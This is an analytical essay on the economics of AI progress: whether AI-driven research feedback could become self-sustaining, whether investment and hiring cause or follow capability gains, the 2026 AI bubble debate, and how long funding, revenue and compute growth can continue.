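Extra money and people can also have an indirect effect. They help to produce a better model, which then helps with the research on the next one. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would be strong enough for *self-sustaining acceleration*, which means that progress keeps getting faster even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. In simplified form, their condition is:

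return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research, λ/β, is estimated at about 1. The effect of efficiency on capability is the 6.5 ECI points given earlier. The effect of capability on research effort is largely unknown, but the condition holds if it is above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

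They compared this threshold with the experience of Anthropic's engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineering work. Anthropic later surveyed engineers about Claude Mythos Preview, and they reported that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold. Productivity would have had to rise more than elevenfold to meet it.

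This conclusion depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues assume a threefold gain in efficiency each year, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found a sixfold gain, and another estimate they cite is tenfold. Keeping their other assumptions, the threshold changes as follows:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
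|---|---|
| 2.5x | 18% |
| 3x | 15% |
| 6x | 9% |
| 10x | 7% |

Anthropic's 9% falls just short with a sixfold gain and passes with a tenfold gain. But 9% is almost certainly too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply 2–4% per point. These figures also describe people's own tasks, and labour is only one input to research. The feedback was probably too weak to sustain itself over this period, although an average over more than a year would hide a recent increase.

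Feedback below the threshold can still greatly increase the long-run effect of extra people and compute on algorithmic efficiency. At 9% per point, a 1% gain in efficiency eventually leads to a further gain of about 0.56%, then another 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. Feedback would therefore more than double the long-run effect. At 4% per point, it would add about a third. METR's estimate of a recent, largely AI-driven doubling of the pace is therefore consistent with the finding that the process isn't yet self-sustaining.

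One reason for doubt is that agents seem to run out of useful ideas quickly. METR gave six AI models the already well-optimised NanoGPT code from March 2026 and computing power for experiments. It calculated each model's *expenditure horizon*, the budget up to which an agent achieves at least as much as people would for the same money. The results ranged from $0 to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no real improvements, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found some before their progress levelled off.

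METR's explanation is that agents pick the easy improvements first and can't reach many of the others. If that also holds inside AI companies, a tenfold increase in spending on agents would bring much less than ten times the benefit. But the experiment tested only agents working alone, and people who use agents may do better than people or agents working alone. METR also thinks its set-up was inefficient, because experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. It doubts that a better set-up would have raised the maximum gain by much.

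Feedback could also speed up AI development only briefly. For example, if code already runs at half its theoretical maximum speed on existing chips, AI can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising an algorithm, from broad ones that are useful in the wider economy. Progress in narrow capabilities could accelerate without a similar change in broad ones, and a measure weighted towards coding would then overstate the general pace.

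*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways better technology helps AI research. It can provide more AI labour for the same compute, or it can let AI do tasks that previously only people could do. The difference matters because the paper treats research tasks as complements, so the tasks that only people can do limit how much progress on the others helps. But the model leaves out compute for experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of chips would stop the process.

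Two researchers who worked on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* were more cautious about ruling out an acceleration than its central estimate might suggest. Writing for METR (2026), they called their estimates very loose. They listed several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fade, but didn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

The pace of AI progress doesn't necessarily show whether AI is speeding up its own development. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a simple model to show that progress can be rapid without feeding on itself, and that feedback can pass the critical point before any acceleration is visible. Companies that learn from each other's improvements can pass that point together even when none would alone. In simulations for *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, researchers could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within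 two to three months. But they simulated a sudden change, and Epoch AI acknowledges that a real acceleration might be more gradual.

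## Do investment and hiring cause progress, follow it, or only show what people expect?

More research effort probably makes AI improve faster, but a rise in spending need not be the reason that progress picked up in a given year. Companies may spend more because their models have already improved, or because money is cheap and their rivals are spending too. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

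| Explanation | When spending rises | When spending falls |
|---|---|---|
| Spending causes progress | Models improve faster afterwards | Progress slows afterwards |
| Spending follows progress | Models had already improved | Progress had already disappointed |
| Spending reflects expectations, interest rates or fashion | Other markets are often rising too | Progress may carry on as before |

All three can be true at once. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion as demand surged for models that write code and act as agents. In April, according to Epoch AI, the company signed contracts with Amazon and Google for several gigawatts of extra computing capacity. Better models brought in customers, whose money helped pay for chips. Anthropic will use some of those chips to develop its next models, so its spending followed progress and will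 probably also cause more of it.

### The order of events

The chip boom of 2023 is the clearest case of spending that followed progress. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Nvidia's AI-related sales grew more than fourfold the next year, so the chips sold in the boom can't have helped train the model behind ChatGPT's release.

Some hiring follows progress in the same way. For example, Anthropic's job postings have shifted towards sales, and a company mostly needs salespeople once it has something to sell. These employees add to headcount, but the models improved before they were hired.

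When spending comes before progress, that order alone doesn't show that one caused the other, because people act on forecasts. Toy shops order extra stock in autumn because they expect demand to rise at Christmas, but their orders don't cause that rise. If investors correctly expect AI to improve, they will invest before it does, even if their money contributes nothing to the improvement.

Better evidence comes from changes in funding that have nothing to do with technology. Ma and Zimmermann (2023), in *Monetary Policy and Innovation*, looked at what happened to American innovation after the central bank unexpectedly raised interest rates. Their measure of these "shocks" leaves out rate changes the bank made in response to its own economic forecasts. Since such a shock is not a reaction to a new invention, any later change in innovation is more likely to be an effect of the shock.

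After a shock of one percentage point, venture capital investment fell by about 25% over the next one to three years, and companies' research spending fell by 1–3%. Patenting in important technologies fell by up to 9% within two to four years. Funding cuts therefore seem to reduce innovation after a delay.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of money, though, because higher interest rates also weaken demand for new products, which makes research less profitable even for a company with plenty of cash. Employ America, a research group, says the 25% estimate is imprecise. According to NBER's *Monetary Policy, Interest Rates, and Innovation Spending*, the rate changes date from 1969 to 2007, before the present AI boom. Patent counts are also a poor measure of what AI systems can do.

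### The slump of 2021–2023

Corporate investment in AI fell by 44% between 2021 and 2023, yet OpenAI released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that period. This suggests that total investment is a poor guide to the speed of AI development.

Stanford HAI reports the fall but doesn't explain it. Interest rates are the most obvious cause, since the US Federal Reserve raised its main rate by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and July 2023. Investors in young companies are paying for profits that may be ten years away, and higher rates make distant profits worth less today:

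present value = future profit ÷ (1 + interest rate)^years

At an interest rate of 2%, a profit of $100 in ten years is worth $82 now. At 5% it is worth $61, a quarter less, even if expectations about the technology haven't changed.

Ma and Zimmermann's estimate of a 25% fall can't be scaled up to the whole rise in interest rates in 2022 and 2023, because multiplying it by five would give an impossible fall of 125%. The estimate applies to a small, unexpected change in rates, whereas much of that rise was a response to inflation.

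Other evidence suggests that the slump had little to do with AI itself. Venture capital of all kinds grew by 20% a year from 2012 to 2021, then shrank at a rate of 30% a year from 2022 until at least the summer of 2023. Private investment in AI companies shrank by an average of 15% a year over 2022 and 2023. Investors therefore cut back less on AI than on start-ups in general, although the two series define investment differently. *Beyond the short run*, a 2025 working paper, found that firms in the euro area cut their innovation spending by an average of 20% as the central bank raised rates from 0% to 4.5%.

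The drop in acquisitions lowered the total even more, but acquisitions don't directly fund development. A hospital-software firm that sells for half of what it would have sold for in 2021 has the same programmers and budget as before the sale.

Most of the companies in the investment total were also not building frontier models. Anthropic spent $0.43 billion on compute in 2023, about 0.4% of what private investors put into AI companies that year. Frontier developers needed so little of this money that their budgets could grow several times over while total investment fell. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release and in the middle of the slump.

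The same mismatch appears in hiring. The share of American job postings that asked for AI skills also fell in 2023, according to the figures Lightcast published at the time.

A time lag between total investment and progress could explain GPT-4, but it makes the later speed-up harder to explain. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so much of the money for it must have been raised and spent before the slump was far advanced. With a lag that long, however, the cuts of 2022 and 2023 should have slowed progress in 2024 and 2025. Instead, the best ECI score began to rise almost twice as fast.

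Progress might have been even faster without the slump, but the simpler explanation is that most of the lost money would never have gone to frontier developers. The episode therefore shows that total corporate investment doesn't track the yearly pace of AI development. It doesn't rule out that money speeds up frontier research, because that research kept its funding.

### How long money takes to become a model

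The delay between investment and progress depends on whether a developer can rent chips that are already running. If it can, experiments can start almost at once, but the research, training and testing might still take six months to a year. After OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it spent about seven months on testing and other preparation before releasing the model.

Installing new chips adds a delay between buying them and using them. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that its hardware started earning money about three months after delivery. By late 2025 the delay had fallen to weeks. Nvidia may also record a sale before the cloud company has the chips, for example when it sells to a server manufacturer, so the gap between chip sales and usable compute can be longer than the installation time.

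A shorter delay between selling AI chips and installing them can make computing power appear to grow faster. The world's stock of AI chips, measured by computing power, roughly tripled in 2025. At that rate, installing every chip two months sooner would raise the amount in operation by about 20% with no extra sales. The increase would happen only once, but it could easily look like faster growth in a short data series.

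Installation doesn't always go smoothly either. In November 2026, Elon Musk wrote that getting so much compute "turned on, cooled and working reliably" was incredibly hard. He thought that delays of a few months between paying for compute and earning money from it would tie up hundreds of billions of dollars, as NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk Warns Of 'Nuts' AI Cash Shortage in 2027* (2026) reports. His estimate is plausible because the four largest companies alone plan to spend about $730 billion on capital goods in 2026, or over $180 billion every three months.

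Investment takes longest to affect AI progress when it pays for computing capacity that hasn't been built yet. Anthropic bought much of its compute 12 to 18 months in advance, and OpenAI's contract with Oracle, signed in September 2025, begins only in 2027. Research and training add more time, so money committed to a new data centre may take two or three years to affect a released model.

So no single lag works for comparing spending with progress. The $5 billion of short-term capacity that Anthropic bought in the third quarter of 2026 could improve a model within months, while a data centre begun in the same quarter might contribute nothing before 2028. A correlation between spending and progress over a few years would show very little, because many different delays would fit the data.

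### What investors know

Even if spending only reflected expectations, it could still be useful evidence about the pace of AI development. Investors lose money when they are wrong, so they have reason to think harder than commentators do. Some also know things the public doesn't. A developer deciding how many chips to order has seen the results of its latest experiments, and its staff may have been using an unreleased model for weeks. Amazon and Google may also know more about Anthropic than the public does, because they are large shareholders in the company and its main suppliers of compute.

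This argument works best for the compute that frontier developers order for themselves, and less well for a fund that buys into a start-up with an AI feature or a bank that arranges the deal. How much we can learn from an order also depends on whether the developer would have placed it anyway.

Suppose that progress is as likely to speed up as not. If companies would spend heavily in 90% of cases where they see a speed-up coming, but also in 60% of cases where they don't, their heavy spending raises the probability of a speed-up from 50% to only 60%:

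0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

If companies would spend heavily in just 10% of the cases without a speed-up, the probability of a speed-up would rise to 90%. The argument therefore depends on how often companies spend heavily for other reasons, and rivalry is a strong one. The Straits Times' *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* (2026) reports that large technology companies consider more compute essential to staying competitive. A company can reasonably buy chips because it fears falling behind, even if it has seen no remarkable progress in its own laboratory.

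Investors' beliefs can also be less independent than they look. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has warned that several chipmakers may be counting on the same orders from the same few developers, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*. If three suppliers each expect to win the same $50 billion order, their plans add up to $150 billion of demand when only $50 billion exists. Their expansion plans would then look like separate signs of confidence, even though they all rest on the same forecast.

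A high price doesn't necessarily mean that investors expect rapid progress, either. In a conversation in *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026), the economist Jason Furman pointed out that even a small chance of Anthropic "taking over everything" could justify its valuation. For example, a company with a 1% chance of being worth $100 trillion and a 99% chance of being worth $0.5 trillion has an expected value of about $1.5 trillion. Investors can pay that price while being almost certain that the company won't be worth $100 trillion. If the chance rises to 2%, the expected value goes up by two-thirds, even though the most likely outcome hasn't changed.

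Furman and Jared Bernstein, another economist, also compared how they had invested their own savings. Bernstein had sold some of his holdings in the sector and owned no shares in SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Furman keeps all his financial assets in a fund that holds companies from around the world, and took this as a sign that he implicitly doubted there was a bubble. That seems to read too much into his choice, because people buy such funds when they doubt they can pick shares better than the market, which is a judgement about their own abilities more than about AI.

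### Earlier booms and busts

AI has been through funding booms before, and their funders were sometimes wrong about the technology. In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and the council cut most of its support. DARPA, the American military's research agency, also became less willing to fund open-ended AI research in the 1970s. These cuts are known as the first *AI winter*.

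In the 1980s, companies spent heavily on *expert systems*, programs that apply hand-written rules, and on specialised computers to run them. The programs were expensive to maintain and failed on cases the rules didn't cover. The market for the specialised computers collapsed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose machines could do the same work, and DARPA cut its AI funding soon afterwards.

In both cases, the cuts came after disappointment, so funding was responding to progress. But the investors of the early 1980s had also been confident, and anyone who took their spending as proof that expert systems would lead to general machine intelligence would have been wrong.

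Research on other methods continued despite the cuts. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their influential paper on training neural networks by backpropagation, a method developers still use. In 1989, a group at Bell Labs led by Yann LeCun used it to train a network that read handwritten postcodes. Total AI funding was a poor guide to the value of this work, as it was again in 2023.

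Neural networks did not take over the field until about 2012, however, when researchers had much faster chips and far more data. The ideas behind them survived the second AI winter, but researchers needed more than two decades and a great deal of hardware to show what they could do. This history suggests that money matters to progress.

During the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, investors were right that the internet would become enormous, but they overestimated how quickly they would need the cables. Companies justified laying them with a widely repeated claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing almost 13-fold a year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, found that it was roughly doubling each year. After two years at these rates, expected traffic would be about forty times actual traffic.

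The claim came from WorldCom, which owned one of the largest internet networks and could measure its traffic better than almost anyone. Investors who relied on the company's inside knowledge still lost money. This is a reason to doubt the argument that AI companies must know what they are doing because they can see their own unreleased systems.

When the boom ended, the Nasdaq share index fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and more than half of listed dot-com companies had failed by 2004. The cables stayed in the ground, and The Indian Express' *Could the AI bubble burst?* (2026) argues that the excess capacity made internet services cheaper. The number of internet users worldwide grew from roughly 400 million in 2000 to about a billion in 2005, so an analyst who judged the internet's growth by investment in it would have wrongly concluded that it was in decline.

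Britain's railway boom of the 1840s left behind an even larger share of what investors had funded. Railway investment peaked at 6.7% of national income and the crash ruined many investors, but about 90% of the track built during the boom eventually became part of the national system. Newer AI chips make older ones obsolete within a few years. If AI investment collapsed, developers would have cheap compute, but it would become outdated much sooner than a railway line or a buried cable.

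### The dispute over an AI bubble in 2026

In a *bubble*, the price of something rises faster than its underlying value justifies, usually because buyers expect to resell it for more. By autumn 2026, well-known economists and investors openly disagreed about whether AI was in one.

Gary Gensler, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission until 2025, said in November that AI was "already a bubble". He argued that investors fund new infrastructure before the revenue arrives, as they did with electricity in the 1920s and the internet in the 1990s, and that investment eventually levels off and falls (Wilkins, 2026, *Former SEC Chairman Gary Gensler Says AI Is "Already a Bubble"*). He expected prices to fall and the economy to weaken before November 2028.

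Suppliers fund some of Nvidia's customers. The investor Michael Burry, known for betting against American housing before the 2008 crash, believes they fund almost all of them. He thinks real demand from end users is tiny, and he has bet against Nvidia. "Almost all" is hard to accept, because Anthropic's revenue almost covered its operating costs in the first nine months of 2026.

Bernstein calls AI "probably a bubble". He and his co-author Ryan Cummings base this on the gap between what the companies are spending and what they could plausibly earn. Bernstein has since become more worried about debt, because companies that once paid for data centres out of profits now borrow much more.

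By contrast, the market analyst Ed Yardeni expects the boom to continue because demand for computing is still growing rapidly. Asianet Newsable's *Ed Yardeni Says AI Trade Is 'Alive And Well' After Nvidia Earnings* reports that he even welcomes chip shortages, tighter lending and local opposition to data centres as "speed bumps" that make a crash less likely. In *Why the AI bubble fears are overblown* (2026), the journalist Reed Albergotti argues that money won't be what derails AI.

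Several financiers are optimistic too, but some of them stand to gain from a long boom. iDNES.cz's *Nadšení z AI střídají obavy* quotes the head of Morgan Stanley, Ted Pick, as saying that AI-related capital spending could reach $10–15 trillion. Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs led Anthropic's public offering, and banks earn fees when technology companies raise money. Howard Marks of the investment firm Oaktree had less to gain, and he warned in the same weeks that too many investors were chasing the same opportunities.

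Krugman and Furman were undecided. Furman thinks customers can easily switch between AI models, so developers may not be able to charge much. But he also recalls calling Tesla a bubble in April 2017, when it was worth more than Ford or General Motors despite making fewer than 100,000 cars a year. He estimates that its shares have risen by about 2,000% since then.

Most of these people are arguing about prices and profits, and few of them doubt that AI is improving. Bernstein expects it to raise productivity significantly. Krugman compares it to the dot-com boom, in which the technology was important but the biggest spenders captured little of the gain. The economist Justin Wolfers explains in Platypus Economics' *Anthropic's IPO, Tech Outages, and Are We In A Bubble* how competition could make AI very useful and very cheap, which would be good for customers but bad for the developers' profits.

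Share prices can fall sharply without any setback in the technology. Suppose AI provides benefits worth $1 trillion a year, and investors expect the developers to keep 20% of that as profit. If investors pay twenty times yearly profit for the shares, the companies are worth $4 trillion. If competition reduces the developers' share to 5%, the companies are worth $1 trillion. Share prices fall by three-quarters, about as much as the Nasdaq did after 2000, while AI remains as useful as before.

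Prices in 2026 also moved too quickly to reflect changes in the technology. Shares in the memory-chip maker Micron almost quadrupled in three months, then lost more than half their value, as Jared Bernstein recounts in *AI Bubble Update*. By late November, the Nasdaq was 18% below its recent peak. The capabilities of AI models did not rise and fall that sharply over the same months. Part of the turmoil came from Nvidia's board removing its chief executive and then reinstating him.

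Developers and cloud companies kept buying chips. Nvidia's revenue rose from $96.2 billion in one quarter to $107.6 billion in the next. Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 13% after it reported $51.4 billion of quarterly capex, although its revenue had grown by 25%. Its managers were still increasing their investment in AI while its shareholders were losing confidence that it would pay off, so expectations differed even within one company. The chips Alphabet bought matter more to the pace of AI development than the fall in its shares, at least for as long as it can keep paying for them.

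The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the boom rests on technological dead ends as well as unsustainable finances, according to Tom's Guide's *Gary Gensler warns the AI bubble is likely to burst*. If he were right about the technology, progress should be slowing, and a crash would be a late reaction to that slowdown, as in the AI winters. Share prices can't settle whether progress is slowing. The ECI and the time horizon are better tests, and so far both suggest that progress has sped up since 2024.

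## Can spending and hiring keep growing at these rates, and what would a slowdown mean?

The staff and funding of the leading AI companies can't keep growing at recent rates for another decade. Take the market-research headcounts and the funding totals of autumn 2025, and suppose they had kept growing at their average rates until then:

| | OpenAI staff | Anthropic staff | OpenAI funding to date | Anthropic funding to date |
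|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth | 2.0x | 2.4x | 2.2x | 3.5x |
| July 2027 | 26,000 | 11,000 | $280 billion | $270 billion |
| July 2030 | 210,000 | 160,000 | $3 trillion | $12 trillion |
| July 2033 | 1.8 million | 2.4 million | $34 trillion | $520 trillion |

The staff numbers for 2033 are strange but not impossible, since Walmart employs 2.1 million people. If the trend continued to 2047, OpenAI would have 32 billion employees, about four times the world's population. The funding trend would have to end sooner, because the world's total wealth is about $500 trillion.

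These absurd results prove that growth has to slow down, but they give very little indication of when. Investors will presumably stop long before Anthropic's funding equals all the world's wealth. At 3.5-fold annual growth, the company's funding would pass 1% of world wealth in autumn 2029, 10% in summer 2031 and 100% in mid-2033. Lowering the ceiling from 100% to 1% therefore ends the trend less than four years earlier. We can't identify the ceiling from past data, because growth that will eventually level off can look exponential until it gets close to its limit.

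Companies can also find ways around nearer limits, such as the supply of venture capital. On the same trends, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together would have raised about $780 billion by July 2027, over 60% of the $1.2 trillion that American venture capital funds manage. This looked like a serious obstacle in 2025, but the companies found other investors. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, raised $75 billion on the stock market in June 2026, and Anthropic followed in November.

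### How the projections look a year later

Anthropic's staff grew nearly as much as projected. A 2.4-fold increase from 2,300 would have given it about 5,500 employees in September 2026, and IBTimes UK reports 5,300. The projection for OpenAI depends more on the choice of data than on the extrapolation. Extending the lower press figures gives 7,400 employees in July 2027 instead of 26,000.

The funding projections were too low. Anthropic's trend pointed to about $105 billion by September 2026, but the company had raised $141 billion, nearly half of it in a single $65 billion round (The Next Web, *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*). OpenAI's trend pointed to about $105 billion in total by the end of March 2026, but the company raised $122 billion in one round, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI年化营收突破400亿美元！潜在IPO前夕再获强劲增长动能* (2026).

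Anthropic then held the largest initial public offering (IPO) in history. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that it raised $81.3 billion. About $2 billion went to the founders, who sold some of their own shares. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic has therefore raised about $246 billion to date before fees, close to the amount projected for July 2027, eight months early.

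Staying on the trend from here would be much harder. For a running total to grow 3.5-fold in a year, the company has to raise two and a half times as much in that year as in its whole history. Anthropic would need about $615 billion over the next twelve months, or more than seven IPOs of record size. I would be surprised if

 the company managed that.

A break in the funding trend would slow AI development only if the companies depend on new funding. The extrapolation assumes that they spend money about as fast as they raise it, which is wrong for Anthropic because it has spent very little of its investors' money.

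The assumption fits OpenAI better, which spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion (Stan, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, it had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount*, 2026). Revenue therefore covered just under half of its costs, up from 38% in 2025. OpenAI has postponed its IPO to 2027 and is trying to raise money sooner (The Standard, *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales*, 2026). If investors lost interest in AI, it would probably have to cut back long before Anthropic did.

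### Revenue forecasts and results

Since customers now pay for so much of the work, the growth of inputs depends heavily on revenue. Both companies made forecasts in 2025 that can be checked against later results:

| Forecast made in 2025 | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $12.7 billion | $13 billion |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $2.2 billion | $4.0–4.8 billion |
| Anthropic, 2027, "base case" | $12 billion | $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 |
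| Anthropic, 2027, high case | $34.5 billion | $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 |

Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* gives Anthropic's total revenue for 2023 to 2025 as $5.0 billion. The 2025 figure is a range because the 2024 revenue subtracted from that total is uncertain. Anthropic's annualized revenue passed the 2027 base case in the first quarter of 2026.

Extending the trend worked better. Epoch AI calculated that, since each company reached $1 billion in annualized revenue, Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold. At those rates, Anthropic could overtake OpenAI by mid-2026. Epoch AI called this an aggressive way to forecast because such fast growth often slows and Anthropic's had already fallen to sevenfold a year. But in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion and OpenAI's was about $6.7 billion.

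Anthropic's growth has slowed since then. Revenue rose 2.4-fold from the first quarter to the second but only 45% in the third, which is still equivalent to 4.4-fold annual growth. Investors cut their forecasts of its year-end annualized revenue to about $74 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. That was also too pessimistic, as Anthropic passed $74 billion two months early, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

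The companies still expect slower growth in the long run. Anthropic's 2028 target of $190–200 billion implies that revenue will grow about 1.9-fold a year from roughly $53 billion in 2026. In 2025, OpenAI forecast revenue of $100–125 billion for 2029, which implies growth of about 1.7-fold a year. Its past trend would have taken it to $1.4 trillion by then. Both companies have reasons to be cautious in public, and recent forecasts have been too low, but the growth rates they forecast are much more plausible over several years than the past trends.

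The size of the market is one reason growth may slow. If 5 million programmers, lawyers and other professionals each paid $20,000 a year for an AI assistant, they would spend $100 billion in total. Anthropic's annualized revenue alone is not far below that. To keep growing quickly, developers will have to find many more customers or build models that do enough of the work to justify a much higher price. Revenue growth therefore depends on better models, and developers use that revenue to pay for them.

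### How long developers can outgrow the chip supply

Even a company with unlimited money can't rent chips that don't exist. OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to increase their compute faster than the world's supply because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI calls the remainder their headroom and uses a simple example to show how quickly it could run out. Suppose the two companies use 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own every year, while the total only triples:

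share after t years = starting share × (4 ÷ 3)^t

Their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the industry's.

The date depends on the starting share and on the gap between the two growth rates. These are the years until the share would reach 100%:

| Starting share | World compute grows 3x a year | World compute grows 2.5x a year |
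|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| 20% | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| 40% | 3.2 | 1.9 |

The last row roughly matches the five largest developers combined. Growth should slow before any of these dates, because other users will pay to keep their chips. It may slow a little soon. OpenAI expects its data centres to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, its capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2025, down from threefold a year before that.

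The developers could avoid the slowdown if the whole industry built faster, but spending would have to rise steeply. Even with the usual 30% yearly gain in computing per dollar, quadrupling the amount installed each year means spending about 3.1 times as much as the year before. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, capital expenditure would reach about $29 trillion in 2030, a quarter of the $118 trillion that the world economy produced in 2025. Epoch AI concludes that this could happen only if AI made the economy grow far faster.

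AI compute would still grow quickly during a slowdown of this kind. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so chips added that year made up two-thirds of it. If spending then stayed flat and each dollar bought 30% more compute every year, the stock would grow by 87% in the first year, 60% in the second and 49% in the third, ignoring chips that wear out. It would be about 4.5 times as large after three years, compared with 27 times if it had kept tripling.

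### Whether financing is the limit

A shortage of money could end the growth before a shortage of chips does. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined how Anthropic paid for a $50 billion expansion it announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders supplied nearly all of the money, much of it before revenue surged in 2026.

For the chips, the arrangement works like this:

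1. Anthropic agrees to lease more than a gigawatt of Google's chips for five years.
2. A company set up for this one deal borrows $34.5 billion, buys the chips in stages and leases them to Anthropic.
3. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips, and Broadcom, which helps make them, covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

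The other $4.5 billion has no such protection. Lenders charge 8.5% interest on it, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. The 2.75-percentage-point gap is an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's promise to lenders, because the protected lenders are also repaid first. A similar arrangement, with Google covering part of the risk, raised another $15.2 billion for five data centres.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. This looks right for Anthropic, and its IPO supports it. The company sold its shares at $83, above its planned range of $70–78, even though the Nasdaq had fallen more than 11% since early October. It now has about $237 billion, counting its cash at the end of September and the proceeds of the share sales. That would cover just over half of the $451.6 billion in compute and lease commitments due by the end of 2030, even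 if it earned nothing more.

The method is less certain to work on a much larger scale. Broadcom and its financial partners want to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing for several developers by 2028. At the price of the first deal, the chips alone would cost close to $700 billion. Broadcom could owe up to $29 billion on the first gigawatt or so, and about $580 billion if it made the same promise for all twenty. A fall in demand for AI would also hurt many developers at once, so Broadcom might have to pay on several deals just as its own chip sales collapsed.

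Spending growth also depends on investor sentiment. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that the offering failed to revive other AI shares. Anthropic's prospectus warns that it may need more financing "sooner than expected", although prospectuses routinely list even unlikely risks. Financing may therefore limit weaker companies first, while the leaders can still borrow.

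### Forecasts built on revenue and compute

Forecasters who predict when AI will reach a certain level have to make assumptions about future spending and hiring. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to predict when an *automated coder* will exist. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* defines this milestone as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In that update, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median estimate from late 2029 to mid-2028.

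In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two ways to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would require. One uses revenue, and the other uses *uplift*, meaning how much AI speeds up people's work. As *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains, the group runs its model separately with each method, then takes a weighted average of the forecasts.

The revenue method is based on the idea that customers pay more for AI as it does more valuable work. In a discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one suggested sign that an automated coder is close was that income from AI coding would soon exceed the combined income of all software engineers. Revenue has the advantage of coming from real work, whereas a benchmark may test tasks nobody needs.

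The method relies on a stable link between revenue and capability, but revenue can also rise because a company hires more salespeople or fall because competitors cut prices. The result also depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. Suppose, for illustration, that an automated coder arrives when Anthropic's annualized revenue reaches $1 trillion. Growing from $81 billion at the third-quarter rate of 4.4-fold a year, revenue would reach that level in mid-2028. At the 1.9-fold rate implied by Anthropic's own target, it would take until autumn 2030.

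Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from compute instead. In their model, a model's time horizon depends on its effective training compute, and better algorithms come from experiments, which also take compute. Both the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute had grown at roughly constant rates. Together, these assumptions imply that the growth rates are proportional:

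future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

If compute growth halves, the time horizon takes twice as long to double.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, in which models of different sizes use nearly the same algorithms. The time horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after accounting for differences between families and benchmarks. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and they don't consider the test decisive.

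Applying the formula to OpenAI's 2025 forecast of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028, suggests that AI would reach a time horizon of one working month in 2033 instead of 2029. Those dates are for tasks that a model completes half the time. For tasks it completes 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years.

A slowdown delays the stricter milestone more because AI reaches it later, so more of the progress toward it happens at the slower rate. For example, suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months for three years and every fourteen months after that. A milestone five doublings away arrives on schedule, one eight doublings away arrives 20 months late, and one ten doublings away arrives almost three years late.

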